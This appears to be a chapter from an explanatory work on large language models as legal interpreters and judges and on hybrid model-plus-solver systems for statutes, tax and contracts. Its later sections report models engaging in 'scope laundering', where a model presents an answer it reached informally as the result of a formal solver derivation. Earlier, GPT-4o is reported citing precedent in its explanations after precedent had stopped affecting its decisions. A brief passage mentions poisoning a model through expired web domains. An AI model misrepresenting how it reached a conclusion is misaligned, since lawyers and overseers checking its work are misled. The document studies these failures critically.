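American courts often give a word in a statute or contract its ordinary meaning, the meaning an ordinary reader would take from it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a federal appeals court considered whether a landscaper's insurance covered an injury on an in-ground trampoline he had installed. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing one was "landscaping", and it answered that it was. In a separate opinion, he suggested that courts might consult models alongside dictionaries, because models learn from enormous amounts of everyday text. He wrote, "I just want people to know that I did this", as the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* recounts. ChatGPT's answer did not affect the result because, as Norton and Rapoport point out in *Cyber-U*, the court decided the appeal on a different issue.

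Later that year Newsom again consulted language models, this time about "physically restrained", a phrase in the federal sentencing guidelines, in a case where a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him. Newsom asked each of three models the same question ten times, and the answers varied in wording but mostly agreed in substance. In an animal-cruelty case in another court, Judge Joshua Deahl tested a claim about common knowledge by asking a model whether leaving a dog in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat would harm it.

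A judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes that one correct answer exists and that the model can reliably supply it. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), most critics have questioned only the model's reliability. But a word with open texture may have no single correct answer. Suppose that six readers in ten would call the trampoline landscaping and four would not. If the model answers "yes", it gives the majority view but leaves out the disagreement, which is what a court most needs to know about.

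### How steady the answers are

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026) describes an early experiment in which Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams asked GPT which objects count as vehicles under a rule banning vehicles from a park. Its answers matched those of human respondents reasonably well. But lawyers have written about that rule since 1958, so GPT's training data probably contained far more about it than about most contested words. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman measured how close different readings are to a contract term by converting the phrases into lists of numbers and comparing them. For the word "flood" in an insurance policy, "heavy rainfall" came out closer than "burst pipe". Unlike a chatbot's "yes", this method at least gives degrees of fit.

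Language models did worse on more demanding tests. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which answers to questions about legal meaning changed with the wording of the question and the choice of model. The answers correlated at best moderately with those people had given to similar questions. Jonathan Choi reworded each of five legal questions 2,000 times and found that ChatGPT's answers depended on the phrasing. Newsom's thirty queries could not have revealed this, because he repeated one question word for word.

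One reason to expect such results is that developers adjust a model after its first training to produce the kind of answer they want. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho of Stanford says it is a mistake to treat ChatGPT or Claude as "a lookup engine for American English". A speaker at Harvard Law School said that models might be manipulated, citing research in which as little as $60 spent on expired web domains was enough to plant a false fact that later appeared in a model's output.

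Defenders of Newsom's approach can reply that the older methods vary too. Webster's defines a vehicle as a means of carrying or transporting something, which covers a baby stroller, and a judge who dislikes that result can look for a narrower dictionary. A judge who relies on intuition consults only one reader, and judges are not typical readers. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen call the hope that models will reduce these subjective choices a false promise.

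The reply shows that a model need not be perfect to be worth consulting, but using one involves choices about which system to ask and how to phrase the question. Opposing lawyers can check the same dictionary entry, whereas a company may have changed or withdrawn the model by the time they try to repeat the query. However, a judge can ask a model the same question in a hundred ways and publish the range of answers. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that interface design shapes how judges use a model's output. An ordinary chat window shows one fluent answer, so a judge doesn't see how much the answers vary.

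### A simulated war crimes appeal

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested how a model would decide a whole case by repeating an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had run on 31 American federal judges. The judges heard a simulated appeal based on the case of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's highest-ranking officer, whom an international tribunal had convicted of aiding crimes by Bosnian Serb forces. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

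The experimenters varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the judges received a real precedent holding that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and the rest received one holding that it was necessary, which supported reversal. Neither precedent was binding, but both were legitimate reasons for a decision. The experimenters replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants, either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. A defendant's conduct after a war is not a legal reason to uphold or reverse his conviction, although Posner and Saran concede that a judge might treat remorse as a clue to what the defendant had intended.

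In an experiment with judges, the precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 per cent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 91 students at elite law schools, who followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

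Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-4o, which decided it 25 times under each of the four conditions. The trial judgment was too long for the model to read at once, so GPT-4o first summarised the judgment and the precedent, then worked from those summaries. The rates in the table are calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges upholding conviction | Students | GPT-4o |
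|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Like the students, GPT-4o responded to the precedent but not measurably to the defendant. Posner and Saran therefore call it a formalist, meaning a judge who decides by legal materials alone. The table supports a weaker description, because GPT-4o upheld the conviction about three times in four even when the precedent called for reversal. Posner and Saran think this may reflect a bias towards affirming. The students followed the precedent more closely. The judges' figures are uncertain because the 31 judges were spread over four conditions, with about eight in each.

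The judges, the students and GPT-4o all wrote short explanations of their decisions. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99 per cent of its explanations, compared with 61 per cent for the judges. It never mentioned policy, whereas 63 per cent of the students did. Three judges, who had only an hour, gave reasons that fitted the opposite result from the one they had chosen. GPT-4o never made this mistake. No judge mentioned sympathy, so a model trained on judges' published reasons could not learn from them how much sympathy had mattered.

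Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should be too. GPT-4o acknowledged the Croat's work for reconciliation but treated it as outweighed by his crimes, and it upheld convictions more often than before. The instruction also eliminated the effect of precedent on its decisions, but GPT-4o still cited precedent in 89 per cent of its explanations, which would have misled a reader about how it decided.

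### A car accident and two states' laws

A war crimes appeal is unusual, so Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with an ordinary case in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). They used an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 federal judges and reported in *Law Matters* (2022). In the case, a passenger in a car crash suffers $750,000 in damages for pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life. Kansas limits such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska does not, and the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

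Half the judges sat in Wyoming, which has a plain rule applying the law of the place where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment treated this as the state where driver and passenger both lived, which was never the state where the accident happened. It also varied which of the two was more sympathetic.

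The judges reached the expected answer 52 per cent of the time. GPT-5 reached it in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92 per cent, GPT-4o 90, o4-mini 79, Llama 4 Maverick 75, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both 50.

GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the shared home state, wherever the court sat, so it scored 100% in South Dakota and zero in Wyoming. Testing it only on South Dakota cases would have suggested that it understood the law perfectly. Ordinary test scores had been misleading about the pension networks in the same way.

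The judges were not influenced by which party was more sympathetic, but they seem to have disliked the limit on damages. Kansas law was the expected answer for 46 per cent of the judges, but only 31 per cent applied it. The shortfall was eight percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's vaguer standard, which suggests the judges used the freedom the standard gave them.

The judges who chose Kansas law were not as clearly wrong as the scores imply. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota law has only one answer here. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been there, and because the two people shared a home state but had no special relationship such as marriage. Competent lawyers could seriously argue for that view, so the question is arguably hard, and if it is, part of the gap between the judges and GPT-5 is reasonable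 disagreement. GPT-5 gave the same answer all 100 times in South Dakota, which shows that it was consistent but not that the other answer was wrong.

Wyoming's rule allows no such leeway. Yet when the accident happened in Kansas and the passenger was the more sympathetic party, only about a third of the judges applied the limit the rule required.

### Rule-following as virtue and defect

There is a good case for preferring the model. Two passengers with the same injuries and facts should recover the same amount, and a lawyer should be able to tell a client what that amount will be. If a legislature has limited damages, a judge who picks another state's law has overridden elected officials without saying so. People also can't easily plan around a court that reaches the expected answer about half the time.

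Posner doubts that consistency is enough. In a lecture in April 2026, he pointed out that law students are formalists too, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Realists argue that experienced judges depart from a rule when following it would be unjust, and that the law improves because they do. Fuller used the example of a truck in the park to make the same point about words. Later events partly support the realists. Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's limit because it violated the right to a jury trial. Fourteen state supreme courts have rejected limits of this kind.

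But the Kansas court acted openly and gave constitutional reasons that others could criticise, whereas the judges in the experiment mostly did not mention the limit's effect on the passenger. The war crimes study is not evidence of wisdom either, since its judges upheld convictions more often when the precedent pointed to reversal than when it pointed to conviction, which no theory of justice explains. Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, describes a middle course. If the law compels a bad result, she says she will "hold my nose and do it", perhaps adding a footnote urging the higher court to reconsider. A model could follow the rule and add such a footnote, but the experiments asked only for a decision and its reasons.

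Agreement with judges is no better a measure. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the average of several judges' sentences as its benchmark, and every model came closer to that average than the judges did. The researchers conclude that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people. But a program that always chose a mid-range sentence would also come close to the average, and it would treat an unusual offender as an ordinary one.

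### Reasons and results at the human rights court

The judge experiments graded decisions, but in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) graded the reasoning separately. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 30 recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, whose decisions Chalkidis had earlier trained neural networks to predict. The court examines such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with expression, whether domestic law allowed the interference, whether its aim was legitimate, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. In the last step, which is the most open-textured, the court weighs the restriction against its purpose.

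GPT-5.4 worked with three prompts. One gave little guidance, one set out a legal expert's version of the four steps, and one asked the model to work out the steps from the court's guide. Three senior law students compared the results with the court's judgments in 22 of the cases and rated each step from 1 to 5 for how fully the model had dealt with it.

| Prompt | Students' rating of the steps (out of 5) | Correct predictions |
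|---|---|---|
| Little guidance | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's steps | 4.45 | 77% |
| Court's guide | 4.22 | 77% |
| Always answering "violation" | – | 77% |

The expert's prompt produced the best reasoning, but its predictions were no better than those of a program that always found a violation. The first prompt appeared to do better, but only by one case. Across all the graded answers, correct predictions had an average rating of 4.27 and incorrect ones 4.20. With so few cases and so many ratings near the top of the scale, the study could easily have missed a modest connection between ratings and correct predictions. It does show that a well-rated analysis can reach the wrong result.

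One of the cases, *Tergek v Türkiye*, concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that the interference was unlawful. That finding would have ended the case in the prisoner's favour, but GPT-5.4 continued to the later steps as if it had not reached that view. It had relied on a Turkish court's finding, which a higher court had overturned. It also missed the deciding consideration, that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose copies for hidden messages. Part of the failure was due to the facts GPT-5.4 was given, which omitted the parties' agreement that the restriction had a legal basis.

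Those facts came from the finished judgments, as in most earlier prediction studies, and about half the cases might have been in the model's training data. Both should have made prediction easier.

A model's written analysis may also differ from the process that produced its answer. GPT-5.4 used about 1,700 to 3,500 tokens of internal reasoning per case, and OpenAI withholds nearly all of it. Posner cites this problem as an obstacle to replacing judges with AI, although his own experiments suggest that human judges' stated reasons are also incomplete.

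### Theories of law in Supreme Court opinions

Judges who disagree in hard cases often hold different theories of law. One may put the text of a statute first, another its purpose. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces LePhilBench, a test of whether models can recognise these theories and reason from them. It uses 110 Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Three people trained in law answered 14 questions about each opinion, such as whether it follows strict rules or considers consequences. Each question offered two opposing answers and a third, "Unknown/Hard to Say".

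Any two annotators gave the same answer 69 per cent of the time. The strongest models agreed with the annotators nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Models and annotators had difficulty with the same questions, especially whether an opinion favours treating everyone identically or correcting existing disadvantages.

In the second task, the model had to predict how a particular justice would answer the legal question in a case. It received a profile of the justice's leanings on the 14 questions, which it had compiled from that justice's earlier opinions, but not the justice's name or opinion in the case. Without a profile, the ten models chose the majority's answer 91 per cent of the time on average. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mostly to recall of the actual decisions, which all date from 2005 to 2025. Half the justices to be predicted had dissented, so a model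 without a profile could score only 50 per cent.

With the profiles, average accuracy rose to 62 per cent, and the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71. The models now predicted dissenters correctly 41 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent. They could therefore use a theory of law to change their answers, but they usually still predicted that a dissenter agreed with the majority. One of the 14 questions comes close to asking whether the justice is a conservative or a liberal. Removing it left most of the improvement in place, though the remaining answers may reveal much the same thing.

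### Telling hard questions from easy ones

LePhilBench also gives the most encouraging evidence that models can detect disagreement. Every model chose "Hard to Say" more often when the three annotators split two to one than when they agreed, and most often when all three gave different answers. Seven of the ten models differed from annotators most often by declining to choose a side where the annotator had chosen one. The other three, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, differed most often by choosing the opposite side.

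This is a narrower ability than the one Gardner wanted from her program. The models classified existing opinions, and annotators may have disagreed about an opinion because it said little about the topic, which a model could detect from the text. A lawyer needs to know whether a question that has not been decided is open to dispute. Gardner's program could also show which stored example made a question doubtful, whereas the label "Hard to Say" comes with no such example.

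Another possible sign that a legal question is contested is that a model changes its answer when the question is repeated. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked several models which side should win in a set of invented disputes, with the randomness setting at zero. Some models gave inconsistent answers on as many as half the disputes. This inconsistency would be a useful warning if it occurred mainly where lawyers disagree. But GPT-5 never changed its answer on South Dakota's "most significant relationship" test, which divided the human judges and which Posner and Saran consider open.

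The most direct test came from the war crimes study, in which Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to estimate how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 under three conditions and 17 under the fourth. Among the real judges, the share who upheld it ranged from 40 to 100 per cent, so GPT-4o would have given almost the same forecast to a defendant with a nearly even chance on appeal as to one who was certain to lose.

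## Combining language models with formal rules

Researchers now combine language models with logic programs like the one for the British Nationality Act, so that people no longer have to do all the translating. A language model translates the law and the facts into a formal language, a step called autoformalisation, and a program called a solver then derives the answer mechanically.

### From a contract term to a proof

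A hybrid system of this kind works in four steps:

1. The model translates the statute into if-then rules.
2. The model translates the facts of the case into the same vocabulary.
3. The solver searches for a proof of the conclusion.
4. A person can read the proof and correct any rule or fact in it.

Take the European Union's law on unfair terms in consumer contracts. In simplified form, a term is unfair if the parties did not individually negotiate it and it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. A term that the business drafted in advance counts as not negotiated, and a business that claims to have negotiated a term has to prove it. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, describe a test case about a gym. While Maria is signing up, the manager makes up a clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. Maria cannot change it, and the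 manager has no evidence of any negotiation. A model might write:

```
unfair(T) if
    not_negotiated(T) and
    significant_imbalance(T)

not_negotiated(T) if drafted_in_advance(T)
not_negotiated(T) if no_proof_of_negotiation(T)

no_proof_of_negotiation(liability_cap)
significant_imbalance(liability_cap)
```

The last two lines are Maria's facts. The solver needs both conditions of the first rule to prove that the cap is unfair. The manager improvised the clause, so the rule about drafting in advance does not apply, but the rule about missing proof does. The imbalance is a stored fact, so the solver concludes that the cap is unfair and can list each step.

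Kimi K2.5, one of the models Vernie and Grabmair tested, joined the two routes with "and", so that a term counted as not negotiated only if the business had drafted it in advance *and* could not prove negotiation. Under that rule the cap is fair. The solver makes no logical errors in either version, but Vernie and Grabmair conclude that Kimi's version is wrong because the burden of proof exists to protect the consumer and is not an extra condition for the consumer to meet.

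An error in the facts can hide an error in the rules. If a model recorded the clause as drafted in advance just because the gym's manager wrote it, Kimi's rules would give the right answer from a false fact. The open-textured phrase "significant imbalance" raises a different problem. The Imperial College group left "good character" for a person to judge, but here the model has already made the judgment and stored it as a fact, which the solver cannot check.

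### Checking the translation

Vernie and Grabmair had nine models translate ten provisions of EU law into formal rules. For each pair of translations, a solver searched for combinations of facts on which the two would give opposite results, and another model turned some of these into short stories for a lawyer to judge. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, only about half always gave the same result. Translations that shared most of their structure could still give different results in many cases.

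Some disagreements between models reflected real legal disputes. Eight models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans a system that sorts people by race for the police. Four applied the law enforcement exception to any such use, and the other four applied it only if the data was lawfully acquired. The European Commission and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch disagree about the same clause. Gardner's contract program needed stored opposing examples to identify hard questions, but comparing the models' answers revealed this one without them.

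Comparing translations cannot expose a mistake that they all share. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 both required a term to be drafted in advance to count as not negotiated, although the law gives advance drafting only as one clear example. The simplified rules above have a similar flaw because they allow no third route.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, test how faithfully language models translate rules into logic. A model turns a rule into logic, turns the logic back into English, and translates that English into logic again. A solver then tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. On 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas, the versions matched for between 45 and 67 per cent of rules, depending on the model and the subject. Having a model find and repair the faulty step raised this to between 79 and 95 per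 cent. The remaining failures involved nested "and" and "or" conditions, exceptions whose meaning was reversed, and numerical limits that depended on something else. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the check will pass.

### Tax cases with and without a solver

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* compared three methods on the 100 tax calculations in the SARA dataset. In the first, the model calculated the tax itself. In the second, it wrote both the statute and the facts in Prolog. In the third, people had already written the statute in Prolog, and the model translated only the facts, with five similar cases as examples. An answer had to be right to the nearest dollar. If a program failed to run or took longer than ten seconds, the system gave no answer.

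The researchers also estimated what the errors would cost a company that offered the service and paid for its mistakes. If the system overstated the tax, the cost was the overpayment. If it understated the tax by more than $5,000 and more than 10 per cent, the cost was the legal penalty of 20 per cent of the shortfall. Each unanswered case cost $270, which is what the average American spends to file a return.

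| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Estimated cost per return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Model alone | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5 | Model writes rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5 | Model writes facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| o3 | Model alone | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3 | Model writes rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| o3 | Model writes facts only | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60 |
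| GPT-4.1 | Model alone | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model writes rules and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 | $229 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model writes facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |

A service that declined every return would cost $270 per return, and all three models cost more than that when working alone. GPT-5 gave fewer correct answers when it wrote its own rules than when it worked alone, but it cost less than half as much because it made fewer mistakes.

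A few large errors dominate the cost estimates. With hand-written rules, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were almost equally accurate, but their estimated costs were $248 and $16. The formula also assigns a $4,000 cost to overstating somebody's tax by that amount but no cost to understating it, although the taxpayer still owes the money. Requiring two methods to agree made the system more cautious. When GPT-4.1's own calculation had to match the one using hand-written rules, it got 47 cases right and none wrong, but left 53 for an expert.

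Whether a solver helps depends on the question. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on SARA with hand-written Prolog rules. All 12 calculated tax more accurately with Prolog than alone, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 10 to 82 per cent. But all 12 did better alone on the yes-or-no questions. Most of that gap came from questions that required no calculation, such as who counts as a dependant.

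Part of the models' success may come from memory. Kordjamshidi and colleagues asked them to pick out the original wording of a SARA case from among several paraphrases. Adjusted for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro's score was at least 90 per cent and GPT-4o's was about 25 per cent. The researchers then changed the amounts in the statutes and the cases. On yes-or-no questions that required sums, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98 to 73 per cent when it worked alone but stayed at 95 per cent when it used Prolog. Memory may not explain the whole fall, because the amounts in the changed cases' false statements were off by only 1 to 5 per cent, which may have made the statements harder to spot. The answer key came from the same Prolog rules that the hybrid used, so a quirk in those rules could not lower the hybrid's score.

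Hybrids do much worse when the model has to write difficult rules from scratch. In *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), o3 got the best score on 35 hard tax calculations, 44 per cent, by writing Prolog. It scored 34 per cent alone, though with so few cases the difference could be chance. On airline baggage fees, o3 scored 91 per cent with Prolog and worked examples and 38 per cent alone. Many of the models' programs ran without an error message but gave wrong answers.

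### Ten thousand lines of tax forms

*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, October 2026) applied the method to complete tax returns. The researchers had models translate 26 tax forms and their official instructions into Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. Each box on a form became a small function. The system ran this code on returns from a free tax program, compared every box, and had the model rewrite the function for any box that was wrong. The researchers then tested the finished code on new returns written by accountants.

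GPT-6 working alone completed 38 per cent of returns without an error, or 66 per cent with web search. The code it wrote completed 95 per cent correctly on the first attempt and 100 per cent after repair. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 40 per cent alone, 48 per cent with web search and up to 92.5 per cent through code. The published percentages imply that the models working alone were tested on 50 returns and the code on 40, but that difference can't account for gaps this large.

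A perfect score on the test returns does not prove that the code is correct, because the returns exercised only about 73 per cent of its branches (the alternative calculations for different kinds of taxpayer). Han and colleagues therefore tried to prove, for 50 boxes, that Claude Opus 5.5's version always matched the human-written reference program. They succeeded for 43. Six of the seven failures were due to the model's mistakes. The other was due to a mistake in the reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 allowance instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

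Tax forms suit this method unusually well because the tax agency has already interpreted the statute, settled its vague terms as far as it can, and divided the result into numbered boxes.

### Sound inferences that logic rejects

Contracts leave much more unsaid. ContractNLI is a dataset of 607 real non-disclosure agreements, and its annotators marked whether a clause supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled part of it by strict logic in *Know Your Limits*. A clause entails a statement only if the statement must be true whenever the clause is. It contradicts the statement if the two cannot both be true. Every other case is neutral.

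One clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other side disclosed it. The statement to be tested against it is that the recipient may not use the information for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. A lawyer would probably accept that the statement follows from the clause, but it follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which the clause doesn't guarantee. Under the strict definition, the answer is therefore "neutral".

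Relabelling changed 109 answers, 89 of them to neutral. This was 27 per cent of the examples if the total was 400, as the researchers' text states, or 22 per cent if it was 500, as their table shows. Two annotators trained in formal reasoning still disagreed on 19 per cent of labels, mostly over whether a statement was entailed or neutral. The final dataset had 610 examples, including new ones that supplied the missing assumption.

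The strict labels sometimes conflict with how a lawyer would read a contract. One clause covers information regardless of the form in which somebody discloses it. The researchers labelled as neutral the statement that confidential information may include spoken information, because the clause does not list speech as a form of disclosure. A court would almost certainly accept that inference, so a model can lose marks for a correct legal reading.

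Wang and colleagues tested five models in several ways. In plain classification, the model read a clause and a statement and chose a label. In model-run logic, it translated both into formal logic and reported what a solver would conclude. In a third method, the researchers ran the model's translation through Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48 per cent.

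| Model | Plain classification | Model-run logic | Z3 solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Model-run logic beat plain classification for three of the five models and beat Z3 for all five. Some translations were not valid code, and even after three attempts at repair, 24 per cent of DeepSeek's programs and 29 per cent of Llama's were unusable, though none of Claude's were. In 20 per cent of all the examples, Claude's plain classification answered "entailment" when the right answer was "neutral", and using Z3 cut this to 4 per cent. But Z3 also answered "neutral" whenever the translation lacked an assumption that the conclusion needed.

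The higher scores for model-run logic hid a serious fault. Models often reported that the logic proved or disproved a statement when Z3, given the same formulas, found neither. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. The model reached its label informally, without running a solver, and presented it as the result of a formal derivation. Every model did this, at rates from 15 per cent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 per cent for Qwen, or 29 per cent for Qwen when the unusable programs are excluded.

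Scope laundering can raise accuracy. If Claude left a necessary assumption out of its formulas but still answered "entailment" from its general understanding of the contract, it would be marked correct where Z3 would be marked wrong. A lawyer who checked the formulas would then be checking an argument that does not lead to the stated conclusion. Model-run logic therefore looks like a hybrid system but lacks its main benefit, which depends on running the solver.

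Models also invented assumptions. When translating a clause about returning materials on request, one model added permissions and a duty that continued after the contract ended, neither of which was in the text. Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle a neutral case, and asking a lawyer only about those. For the clause on permitted use, the lawyer would only need to say whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

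### Using formal rules to test models

Researchers can also use a solver to grade a language model's answers. They encode the law once, and the solver generates both new questions and their answers, so they don't have to pay lawyers to answer each one. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) does this for American bankruptcy law, whose exemptions let a bankrupt person protect some property from creditors. Legal experts encoded the federal exemptions and those of five states, and labelled more than 500 possessions with the exemptions that could cover each. The program generated 9,765 problems from this material.

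The exemptions have limits, so the debtor has to decide which one to use for each possession. Suppose one exemption covers up to $4,450 in a car and another covers up to $1,500 in any property. A debtor with a $4,000 car and a $1,500 ring should use the car exemption for the car, because using the general one on the car would leave the ring unprotected. Choosing the state law is another problem, because it depends on where the debtor lived during the 730 days before filing.

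Servantez and colleagues scored 13 models from 0 to 1. The full task was to choose the best jurisdiction and the best exemption for every possession. GPT-5 scored 0.93 on basic cases and 0.40 on advanced ones, while Gemma 3 fell from 0.66 to almost zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the advanced cases, with 0.52. Newer models would presumably do better.

Because the program can change one feature at a time, the researchers could look for the cause of the collapse. Increasing the number of possessions from two to eight lowered GPT-5's score on the full task by only 0.03. Irrelevant facts, such as a month spent in another state on a boating course, had little effect on the strongest models' scores on simpler tasks but lowered their scores on the full one. Supplying the correct answers to some earlier steps made four of the six reasoning models worse at calculating the total value of unprotected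 property.

OpenExempt excludes exemptions that depend on phrases such as "reasonably necessary", since a solver cannot produce an answer key for them. A high score would therefore show that a model can carry out long calculations under fixed rules, but not how it handles the open-textured provisions that a bankruptcy lawyer also has to apply.

### Do stronger models make solvers unnecessary?

Evidence from outside law suggests that language models might come to need less help from symbolic programs. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on newly written planning problems, which symbolic programs have long specialised in. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, and the best conventional planner solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none. The SARA calculations show the same trend, with Prolog raising GPT-4o's score by 72 percentage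 points but GPT-5.1's by only one.

Solvers can also make a capable model worse on some tasks. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, found that GPT-4o's average score on logic puzzles rose from 28 to 72 per cent when it wrote code for a solver, but its score on questions that relied on unstated everyday knowledge fell from 82 to 27 per cent. Calculating tax resembles the puzzles because it has explicit rules and many steps. Interpreting a confidentiality clause depends much more on what its drafters left unsaid, which fits the solver's poor results on ContractNLI.

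GPT-6 is much stronger than any of these models, but it still got a third of complete tax returns wrong, even with web search. The code it wrote was right 95 per cent of the time before any repair. The stronger model was better at translating as well as reasoning, so the hybrid improved too. Hybrids can also use far less computation. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) reports nearly perfect results on simple logic problems that small models translated for Z3.

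The strongest reasons for using formal rules in law don't depend on accuracy alone. Once an agency has approved a set of rules, the solver treats two people with the same recorded facts identically, and, as with expert systems, a person can trace a result to a rule and correct it. A language model that answers each case afresh offers neither guarantee, however accurate it is. But an error in a formal rule affects everyone the rule applies to, as happened with Robodebt, and few lawyers can inspect ten thousand lines of Lean code.

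Some researchers hope to train models on the results of formal checking. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes that a model translate law into an extension of Catala, and that a small trusted program check the reasoning and supply a training signal. The design assumes that the model's translation may contain errors.
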